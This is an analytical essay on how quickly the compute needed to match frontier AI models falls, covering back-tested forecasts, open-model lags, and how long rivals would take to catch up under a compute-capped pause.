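In 2025, the forecast based on 3× a year came closest, within about 20% both times. The fitted line was too low by factors of 1.3 and 1.6, and 60× a year was too low by factors of almost four and then eight. The August result is uncertain because gpt-oss-20b may have taken only 2.4 to 3.6×10^23 FLOP to train. If so, the fitted line was closest for August, and 10× a year was not far off.

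The record is also only an upper limit on the compute needed. If a model matches GPT-4 with less compute than forecast, the forecast was too high. If no such model appears, the forecast may be too low, or perhaps nobody tried to build one. On the line Scher fitted to the Artificial Analysis index, the requirement had fallen to roughly 1.4×10^23 FLOP by July 2025, when LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B came out. A decline of 3× a year predicts 4.9×10^23 FLOP for that date, so if EXAONE matches GPT-4, 3× was too slow.

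The absence of matching models is more informative about the forecasts for December 2026, because some of the predicted runs are so small. At 60× a year, matching GPT-4 would now take 2.6×10^20 FLOP, about a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A single H100 chip running at 40% utilisation could do that in about eight days. If this were possible, students and hobbyists would surely have done it. At 10× a year, the run would take 9.3×10^21 FLOP, or about a day on 256 such chips, which many universities could manage. The closest model in Epoch AI's data is Microsoft's Phi-3-mini from April 2024, which used eight times that much compute and scores nine points below GPT-4. The lack of a closer match is fairly good evidence against 10× a year at GPT-4's level over the past two years. It is weaker than the evidence against 60×, since a small team might lack the necessary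 methods or training text.

The result of a back-test also depends on the cutoff. In June 2024 the record consisted of only GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B, which imply that the compute needed fell 4.8× a year. Continuing that trend predicts 7.4×10^23 FLOP for the day Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost exactly the compute used to train it. But a forecaster who had counted DeepSeek-V2 as a match, although its score was 1.6 points too low, would have estimated a fall of 14× a year and predicted 7.5×10^22 FLOP, too low by a factor of more than nine. The first forecast was therefore accurate partly by luck.

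### An argument about DeepSeek-V3

Two users of an online forum argued in 2025 over whether the trend had already passed such a test. One doubted that compute savings continued at a steady rate for more than about a year and a half, and had offered to bet on it. The other replied that GPT-4 was two years old, so by the usual trend a model trained with a tenth of its compute should now match it on software tasks, and that DeepSeek-V3 already did.

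DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, a smaller saving than the trend predicts. If the compute required fell 3.5× a year, it would have fallen ninefold in the 21 months between the two models, and at 4.6× a year it would have fallen further. A defender of the trend conceded the shortfall but pointed out that DeepSeek-V3 was also substantially better than GPT-4. A sceptic thought GPT-4 was inefficient and therefore easy to beat, and suspected that DeepSeek had distilled other models.

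They agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about how to count a model that uses too much compute but also outscores GPT-4. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough conversion from score to compute. DeepSeek-V3 scores 7.2 ECI points above GPT-4. Tenfold more compute adds about 15 points within Meta's Llama 2 family and about 9 within Llama 3.1, so a gain of 7.2 points takes between 3 and 6 times the compute. A smaller model built with DeepSeek's methods might therefore have matched GPT-4 with between a nineteenth and a fortieth of its compute, which would mean that the compute needed fell by 5× to 8× a year.

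On that reading, DeepSeek-V3's defender was right, at least for general capability. The conversion assumes that DeepSeek's methods would have worked as well in a smaller run, but nobody has trained the smaller model. The sceptic's other two objections are harder to dismiss. If GPT-4 was inefficient for its time, part of the measured fall in training compute came from removing that inefficiency, which later developers cannot do again.

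### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher made a more precise forecast in late 2025, choosing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, as the model to match. At the time, it scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted the least training compute that any model scoring at least 65 would have used by 29 September 2026. The critic of Scher's method responded with a rival forecast.

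| | Central forecast, FLOP | Yearly fall it implies | 80% interval, FLOP | Yearly fall it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9×10^23 | 20× | 1.9×10^22 – 1.9×10^24 | 2–200× |
| Critic | 3×10^23 | 13× | 6×10^22 – 1×10^24 | 4–63× |

Scher and the critic had expected to disagree more. Scher thought the critic's number was also quite likely. The critic had partly deferred to Scher's data, and added that a forecast of benchmark scores would tend to overstate catch-up progress as the critic understood it.

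The wide intervals make this a weak test of the yearly fall. Published estimates of that fall range from 3× to 60×, and Scher's forecast would count as correct at either end. A 3× fall would bring the requirement to 1.3×10^24 FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval and just outside the critic's. A 60× fall would bring it to 6.3×10^22 FLOP, which is inside both.

Nobody seems to have scored the forecasts since the deadline passed, and doing so is probably harder than either forecaster expected. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so models from 2026 generally have no score comparable to 65.9. Somebody could still run the old tests on an open-weight model from 2026, but the questions are more likely to be in a newer model's training data.

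The ECI can be used as a substitute. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a score of 145.2 and now estimates its compute slightly higher, at 4.2×10^24 FLOP. In Epoch's data from late May 2026, no model with both a score and a compute estimate had matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with less compute. Taken literally, this means the compute needed to match its score had not fallen in eight months.

That is almost certainly wrong, because the best candidates have no compute estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scores 144.9, which is a tie given the uncertainty in both scores. At 1.8×10^22 FLOP for every trillion tokens of text, the compute for its main training run would have been:

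| Training text, trillions of tokens | Compute, FLOP | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.9×10^23 | Scher's central forecast |
| 17 | 3×10^23 | The critic's central forecast |
| 36 (as for Qwen3) | 6.5×10^23 | A fall of about 6.5× |
| 56 | 1×10^24 | The top of the critic's interval |
| 106 | 1.9×10^24 | The top of Scher's interval |

If Alibaba used about as much text as it had for Qwen3, the result falls within both intervals, but both central forecasts were too low, Scher's by a factor of 3.4 and the critic's by 2.2. Scher's central forecast would be right only if Alibaba had used about 11 trillion tokens, which would have reversed its practice of training small models on ever more text. That forecast was therefore probably too optimistic as of February, though other developers had seven more months to improve on Alibaba's result before the deadline. The calculation also leaves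 out reinforcement learning, which may have used substantial compute in a 2026 reasoning model. The final result probably fell within both intervals, but we can't tell which central forecast was closer to it.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have measured time lags more often than falls in compute, because measuring a lag requires only release dates and scores. Epoch AI measured a three-month lag for open-weight models up to October 2025, equivalent to about 7 ECI points, and a four-month lag for early 2026, equivalent to 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Chinese models, open or not, have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap is about how long Chinese developers took to match GPT-4.

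The three- and four-month figures are probably too short. Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. The difference comes mainly from Epoch AI's lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI also says its method may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot tune for, and because leading companies do not always release their strongest models.

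Measurements on narrower tasks support a longer lag. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI found open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities and about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. According to NDTV, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's figures suggest the gap is shrinking, while Epoch AI's suggest it is growing slightly, so there is no clear trend.

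In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) also judged in February that the gap was holding steady at about six months, and that a lag of six to nine months was most likely from then on. The later measurements fall mostly at or just below the bottom of that range, so the forecast has done reasonably well so far. Lambert had expected the gap to grow because the leading American companies spend so much more.

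### Why a short lag does not mean a fast fall in compute

A lag measures how long followers took to catch up, not how much compute they used. Llama 3.1 405B took sixteen months to match GPT-4 and used nearly twice the compute. A short lag can also make progress look too fast. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1, passed OpenAI's first, o1-preview, after only four months. In a rough comparison, Epoch AI puts R1 at 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's full o1 at 4×10^25. If o1-preview took about as much compute as o1, that is a tenfold saving in four months, or more than 600× a year, which no real trend could sustain. DeepSeek had already been training models with much less compute than OpenAI, so the comparison counts an existing difference as four months of progress.

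Followers also gain from buying more chips. Suppose a follower has 1/r of the leader's training compute when the leader releases a model. The follower's compute then grows g times a year, and the compute needed to match that model falls a times a year. The follower catches up after L years, when

(g × a)^L = r, so L = ln(r) / ln(g × a)

With a tenfold gap in compute, the expected lags are:

| Yearly fall in required compute (a) | Lag if the follower's compute grows 5× a year | Lag if it grows 2× a year |
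|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10 months | 15 months |
| 5× | 9 months | 12 months |
| 10× | 7 months | 9 months |
| 60× | 5 months | 6 months |

Raising the yearly fall in required compute from 3× to 60× only roughly halves the lag in the first column. Lags are therefore a poor way to choose between estimates of the fall, because a small error in the lag becomes a large error in the rate. For example, if the gap in compute was tenfold, the average Chinese lag of seven months implies a fall of about 10× a year if the followers' compute grew 5× a year, and 26× if it only doubled each year. With a fivefold gap and 5× growth, the same lag implies a fall of 3× a year.

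The actual growth rate of training compute differs between developers. By Epoch AI's estimates, the compute for DeepSeek's largest models rose from 3.3×10^24 FLOP for V3 in December 2024 to 9.7×10^24 for V4-Pro in April 2026, or about 2.3× a year. For leading models in general it grew roughly 5× a year, so better methods must have contributed more to DeepSeek's improvement than to theirs.

### Developers with a tenth of the compute

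Companies that compete with far less compute than the leaders offer a partial natural experiment, because export controls and limited money restrict their compute much as a policy might. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more. Yet open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant time, even though the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

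DeepSeek is the closest example of a developer improving its models with nearly constant compute. Between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 in December 2025, the estimated compute for its models grew by only about a quarter, while their ECI scores rose from 133.1 to 146.5, or about 14 points a year, the same rate as the frontier. Better methods had the same effect as using 6 to 24 times as much compute, based on the conversion from points to compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.

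Half of the gain came in the first month, when DeepSeek added reasoning training to V3 and released the result as R1, which scores 139.9. Developers can switch to reasoning only once, so the other half of the gain is a better guide to steady progress. That half took more than ten months and is equivalent to using about 2.5 to 5 times the compute. V3.2 also benefited from further reinforcement learning, which the compute estimates may not fully include.

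DeepSeek made these gains after OpenAI's o1-preview had shown other developers that reasoning training worked. Epoch AI gives a similar example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a follower that learned a new method on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy finished methods.

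Learning from a stronger model's answers saves more compute, but the smallest models benefit least. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models further. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on GPQA, not far below R1's 71.5%. The version with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, slightly below the original GPT-4, but it scored 83.9% on MATH, about 30 points above GPT-4. A very small model can therefore learn a lot of mathematics from a stronger one without much of its scientific knowledge, so a forecast of when it will match GPT-4 depends heavily on the test.

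Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, thinks that training on stronger models' outputs probably reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold across a broad range of abilities. Ho thinks copying and original research help less, because the leaders can do both too. Ho calls the evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough, but concludes that better efficiency is probably not enough for a developer with a tenth of the compute to compete at the frontier. This is compatible with the short lags, because a follower can keep matching the previous year's best model without catching up to the current one.

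These companies also have plenty of compute by most standards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took almost half as much compute as GPT-4, so we can't infer much from DeepSeek's record about what a developer limited to a hundredth of GPT-4's compute could do. Compute also wasn't assigned to companies at random. DeepSeek may have kept up because it has unusually good researchers, and less successful companies with the same amount of compute get much less attention.

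The most important difference between the period since 2023 and a pause is that the frontier kept moving. The leaders' new models helped the followers but also raised the level they had to match. The measured lags combine these two effects, which can't be separated using the record from this period because the leaders never stopped for long enough.

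## Predicting catch-up when the frontier is paused

If the leading developers stop training stronger models, the level others have to match stops rising. How long a rival takes to reach it then depends on how much less compute the rival has and how fast the training compute needed to reach that level falls.

Suppose the last frontier model took F operations to train, a rival can use R operations for one model, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year. If the rival's compute stays fixed, the formula for a follower's lag becomes

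years to catch up = log(F/R) / log(a)

Suppose a hypothetical frontier model was trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, about 24 times GPT-4's estimated compute, and a rival is capped at 10^24 FLOP. The rival can match the model once the training compute needed to do so falls 500-fold. If it falls 10× a year, that takes log(500)/log(10), or 2.7 years.

If there is no cap and the rival's compute grows by a factor of g each year, log(a) becomes log(a) + log(g). The last two columns of the table show examples.

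| Yearly fall | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Starts at 10^24, fixed budget | Starts at 10^24, compute grows 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 5× | 3.9 years | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 20× | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |

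A rival with a fixed budget can still buy more compute each year because chips get cheaper. The compute a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, which makes g about 1.4. The 3.5× in the last column comes from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), which multiplies growth in spending (2.6× a year) by growth in operations per dollar (1.35×). That figure was a guess about leading companies, so it describes a rival that increases its spending as fast as they do.

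A cap on a rival's compute makes the most difference when the compute requirement falls slowly. If the requirement falls 3× a year, the cap more than doubles the wait compared with letting the rival's compute grow 3.5× a year. If the requirement falls 60× a year, the cap adds only about four months.

An error in the frontier model's compute matters much less than an error in the yearly fall in required compute. If the model took 10^27 FLOP instead of 5×10^26, the wait under a cap grows by about eight months at 3× a year and by less than four at 10×. But the 2–50× range for that yearly fall that Anson Ho gave for Epoch AI produces waits of 1.6 to 9 years. The formula gives the date when a large enough run becomes possible, and preparing and completing the run would take some months more.

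GPT-4 provides a rough check on the formula. If GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP had been the frontier and rivals had been limited to 10^24 FLOP, the formula would predict a wait of 2.8 years at 3× a year, 1.9 at 5× and 1.3 at 10×. Phi-4 matched GPT-4 within that limit after 21 months. Based on its chip hours, though, Phi-4 slightly exceeded the limit. If that estimate is better, Qwen3-30B-A3B was the first to match GPT-4 within the limit, after 25 months. Both waits are close to the 5× forecast, but the frontier kept advancing during that time, which helped the followers.

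### What happens to a leader's advantage

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, helps explain why a pause changes the leader's position so much. The paper describes a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Both contribute to the access effect, which makes old achievements cheaper to match, and to the performance effect, which keeps a large developer ahead.

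A pause removes the performance effect for the leader but leaves the access effect for everyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe something similar when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so better methods could hardly improve the leaders' results, and weaker developers could catch up. But a natural ceiling also stops the followers, so they can't overtake the leaders as they could if only the leaders paused.

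The leader may keep more of its advantage than we would expect from its frozen model alone. Suppose it keeps researching during a two-year pause and makes its frontier training 3× more efficient each year. When it resumes, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would be worth 4.5×10^27 FLOP with the old methods. A rival that had just matched the old model would be behind again within months. The leader would lose this advantage if the pause also stopped its research, or if the rival learned the same methods.

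Large developers have become better at keeping their methods private. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these details for GPT-4. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, new methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. If a pause left many researchers without interesting work, more of them could change companies and take methods with them. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, because switching to a competitor's product is inconvenient.

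The formula applies only to rivals that train their own models. If a developer releases a frontier model's parameters, or someone steals them, anyone who obtains the parameters has the model's capabilities immediately.

### Learning from the paused models

In a pause, followers could still learn from the paused models, but no better teachers would arrive. That help is therefore better treated as a one-off saving than as part of a yearly rate:

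years to catch up = (log(F/R) − log(d)) / log(a)

Here d is the factor by which a teacher reduces the compute required, and a is the factor by which all other methods reduce it each year. If d is 6, the low end of the estimate for Phi-4's training data and post-training, and a is 2, a rival capped at 10^24 FLOP needs 6.4 years to catch up. Without a teacher it needs 9. Both are much longer than the 2.7 years it would need if the requirement fell by a steady 10× a year, so the forecast depends heavily on how much of the past rate came from teachers.

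Whether the teachers remain available depends on the kind of pause. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing models, including current versions of ChatGPT. By their count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, so developers under the cap would have plenty of teachers stronger than anything they could train from scratch.

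The same proposal treats any further training of old models as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap for new models. This is a tight limit for modern reasoning training. If hardware utilisation was typical of pre-training, the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 took between 2.6 and 4.0×10^23 FLOP, so the proposal would have prohibited it.

Models that governments consider too dangerous to use would probably be much less available. Barnett's *The Closing Window* would allow people to run existing models only because they are not yet catastrophically dangerous. If a paused model were that dangerous, its use would also need monitoring, and rivals would have less opportunity to learn from it. Scher and colleagues also mention barring countries outside the agreement from using AI models over the internet.

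One commenter on the MIRI analysis found it reassuring that small models learn from large ones. If that is the main reason small models have become so efficient, there is good reason to expect slower progress beyond the paused level, because a cap would prevent new large models from being trained. This is less reassuring about progress up to that level, because the large models already exist.

### Research with limited compute

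A cap could also slow catch-up by making it harder to develop better methods. Barnett tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) by cataloguing 36 pre-training improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated how much compute the experiments in the original research paper had used.

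Many of the 36 improvements took very little compute to develop. Nine used a negligible amount, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only short tests. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, roughly a fiftieth of the compute used to train GPT-2. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if each project had been limited to GPT-2's training compute, or to eight H100 chips. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is around 500 times GPT-2's training compute.

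These figures include only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and anything that closed companies kept private. But Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner, so some of the excluded improvements might have been possible too.

Future methods may need more compute. Among the improvements that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5× a year. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level could then start to seriously restrict research. Some of the growth may have happened only because researchers had more chips to use.

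Counting improvements gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how much compute each method saves and whether the saving depends on scale. By their estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by 20–50× and mixture-of-experts designs cut it by 7–11×, but both need large runs to show their full benefit. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary position embedding, which tracks word order, help at every scale but saved only about 1.7× each.

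They tested the distinction by adding methods one at a time to small language models of two sizes. The table gives each method's compute-equivalent gain, where a value below 1 means the method made training less compute-efficient.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
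| Multi-query attention (saves memory when running a model) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods hurt the smaller model and had almost no effect on the larger one, which fits the idea that they need scale, but neither reduced the compute needed. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent methods also fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they may not be fully independent of scale. The experiment used two small models and a fixed number of training steps, so it can't show what happens at 10^24 FLOP.

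*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the researchers, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to methods that depend on scale. It concludes that limits on hardware would slow discovery of the most valuable ones. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replied that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to detect many scale-dependent effects.

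That reply weakens the case that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop progress. A hundred H100s running for a day at 40% utilisation perform about 3.4×10^21 operations, less than 1% of the cap. Sanderson and colleagues also report that mixture-of-experts designs help most above 10^23 FLOP, and the cap allows part of that range. So developers could still discover many new methods and use most of the known ones. They would miss methods that help only in much larger runs, and nobody knows how valuable those are.

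A calculation by Forethought, based on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, indicates how large the slowdown could be. Pre-training efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing, but by Forethought's estimate it would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The compute required would then fall by about 1.9× a year instead of 3.3×, and the wait in the example with a 500-fold gap would increase from 5.2 to 9.7 years. This is only illustrative, because 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of the proposed cap and the switch to the Transformer accounts for most of the gain even at the slower rate.

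### Targets above GPT-4's level

The best-supported estimates are that the training compute needed to match GPT-4 falls by about 5× to 9× a year. A frontier model trained with 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 might be easier or harder to match.

Some evidence suggests that catching up to a frontier more capable than GPT-4 would be easier. In the MIRI analysis, the yearly fall in required training compute was two to three times as large for index scores between 30 and 40 as at GPT-4's level. Another method whose advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, could have this effect because it would save more compute on a difficult target than on an easy one.

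But each of the higher rates covers less than a year, soon after the first model reached the capability level. The first model is often inefficient, and followers can quickly remove the obvious waste. At GPT-4's level, the training compute needed fell much more slowly after Phi-4. Applying a first-year rate to a five-year pause would probably make catch-up look much too fast.

Followers trying to match a recent frontier model would also have fewer known improvements to add. Followers matched GPT-4 partly by adding reasoning training, which GPT-4 lacked. The commenter who found distillation reassuring noted that leading models already use it, so matching them with less compute would require some other new technique.

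The size of the required fall is another reason for caution. Between GPT-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the training compute needed to match GPT-4 fell 30-fold. In the example, a 10^25 FLOP cap requires a 50-fold fall, which is not much larger. A 10^24 FLOP cap requires a 500-fold fall, and no reliable series of models has yet shown a fall that large at a fixed, broad level of capability.

The compute requirement can't keep falling forever. Redwood Research suggests that efficiency at a fixed capability is easier to improve at first than capability at the frontier, but probably has lower absolute limits. Knowledge may impose one such limit, because a model has to process a lot of text to learn many separate facts, and each token takes compute. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from far less data than current AI models do, so much more efficient methods should be possible, which suggests the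 limit is still distant.

A floor on the compute requirement would affect the most restricted rivals first. Suppose the requirement approaches 1% of the frontier model's compute, or 5×10^24 FLOP, and the part above that floor shrinks by 10× a year. A rival capped at 10^25 FLOP would then catch up in 2.0 years instead of 1.7, and one capped at 10^24 FLOP would never catch up. The formula can't be used to predict this, because a fall toward a floor looks almost the same as a steady exponential fall until the floor is close.

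### AI systems that do research

So far, the pace of improvement has depended mostly on human researchers. AI systems could change that during a pause, because a pause in training does not stop anybody from running existing models. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

If AI researchers doubled the speed at which methods improve, they would halve the wait. The compute needed would fall 100× a year instead of 10×, and the 2.7 years in the example would become 16 months. A larger acceleration is possible if better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI.

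Whether this feedback would grow or fade depends on the returns to research. In the usual measure, which Ho explains for Epoch AI, returns equal 1 if doubling all the research effort so far also doubles compute efficiency. If returns are above 1, the process speeds up by itself. Existing estimates fall both above and below 1. Many assume that efficiency improved by only 3× a year, which probably biases them downward. But they also count gains from larger training runs as results of research, which biases them upward.

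Ho thinks the need for compute would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, though less so if better data drives most of the progress, since improving data may not require larger runs. If AI research were automated, Ho gave about a 15% chance of a roughly 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year. At that pace, a 500-fold gap would close in six to seven months. A long pause would therefore be hard to rely on if the paused models could already do most AI research.

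### Faster and slower catch-up

The four cases below use the same frontier model, 5×10^26 FLOP, and the same cap, 10^24 FLOP.

| Case | Assumption | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast methods, perhaps with AI researchers | 60× a year | 1.5 years |
| The trend at GPT-4's level continues | 5–9× a year | 2.8–3.9 years |
| Teachers help once, then progress slows | 6× at once, then 2× a year | 6.4 years |
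| No teachers, only better text and published recipes | 1.57× a year | about 14 years |

The argument for fast catch-up is strongest at the beginning of a pause, when followers can still learn from stronger models and remove known inefficiencies. A single discovery could also shorten the wait suddenly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3–45.7×. If the compute needed otherwise falls 3× a year, another improvement of that size would shorten the wait by 1.8 years.

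The argument for slow catch-up becomes stronger as the pause goes on and these easy gains run out. The 1.57× rate, which comes from very small training runs without post-training, is probably too low even then.

If research stays legal and teacher models stay available, rivals capped at 10^24 FLOP seem most likely to catch up in about three to six years. This estimate allows for progress at roughly the past rate at first and slower progress later. Catching up much sooner would probably require automated research or a major discovery.

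### Lower caps and limits on research

Proposed compute limits span a much wider range than this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (PauseAI), with 10^23 (Bilge) and 10^24 (Trager and others) in between. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals, by Miotti and by Aguirre, that would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP and regulate it above 10^25. If the requirement fell 10× a year, every tenfold reduction in a cap would add one year to the wait. A cap of 10^21 FLOP would delay matching the example model by 5.7 years, while a cap of 10^27 would not delay it.

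If the compute needed to reach a capability keeps falling, a fixed cap on training compute can only delay that capability. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments would need both falling caps and some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but rely more on restricting research than on a schedule of ever lower caps. Their draft lets a technical body adjust the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director could lower them immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which could veto it.

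Scher and colleagues don't want to depend on lower caps alone, because the cap would have to fall as fast as the compute requirement to keep the best permitted model at a constant level. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the cap would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no approval, after 4.2 years if the requirement falls 3× a year and after two years if it falls 10×. Inspectors would also have to monitor smaller computers. The draft sets that limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s. At 3× a year, the same protection would require monitoring single H100s after two and a half years, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway.

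Their draft would therefore restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose models or greatly reduces the compute needed to train them, as well as research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling would remain legal. They estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier progress, and such rules might be enforceable because they would cover so few people.

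They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". It would delay useful as well as dangerous technology, and a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They answer that superintelligent AI would concentrate power far more if somebody built and controlled it. This will persuade only readers who think such AI could realistically be built soon.

Forethought questions Scher and colleagues' case for research limits, which rests partly on the historical 3× annual fall in required training compute. If much of that fall came from methods that became more valuable as compute grew, progress under a hard compute cap would be slower, and a research ban would be less necessary. The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while holding back new methods. *AI 2040*, for example, proposes increasing the largest runs from 10^26 to 10^32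 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Larger runs would make scale-dependent methods more obvious, so it would be harder to prevent their discovery.

The objection is a good reason to expect a cap to last longer than the 3× figure suggests, but the cap would still need adjusting. Better training text and learning from stronger models account for much of the fall in required compute since GPT-4, and both can help a developer whose compute stays constant. Barnett's catalogue also suggests that small experiments can produce important new methods. A government could reasonably start with a cap, watch how quickly permitted models improve, and add research limits if they improve too fast. Scher and colleagues point out the risk that a sudden advance like the Transformer would leave little time to react.

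Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Josephson notes that improvements which work at any scale make it hard to choose a threshold, and that methods for using more compute when a model runs make it harder still. A cap on training doesn't directly limit those methods.

### The value of a year or two

A pause can be useful even if it ends before every danger is gone. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that how well society can prepare for a harmful capability depends largely on how long it takes to spread after a leader discovers it. In that time, leaders could use their stronger models to find and repair software vulnerabilities before others could exploit them with weaker models, and governments could require thorough tests. Such preparation works less well where attack is much easier than defence, as may be the case with biological weapons.

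Some researchers also hope that AI could do much of the work of making later AI safe, in which case even a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or unsafe to rely on. They want an agreement that could last for decades, but accept that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, even if it proved too short.

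How long the leaders stay ahead during a pause depends on the strongest rival outside it. A rival with a fifth of the frontier's compute, growing 3.5× a year, would catch up in about eight months if the compute needed to match the frontier fell 3× a year, and in five to six months if it fell 10× a year. These estimates are close to the six months that Scher and colleagues expect from a pause by the United States alone. A lead of a year or two is more realistic if China also pauses. The case for using that lead is strongest if the leaders have decided in advance what they need to finish before rivals catch up.
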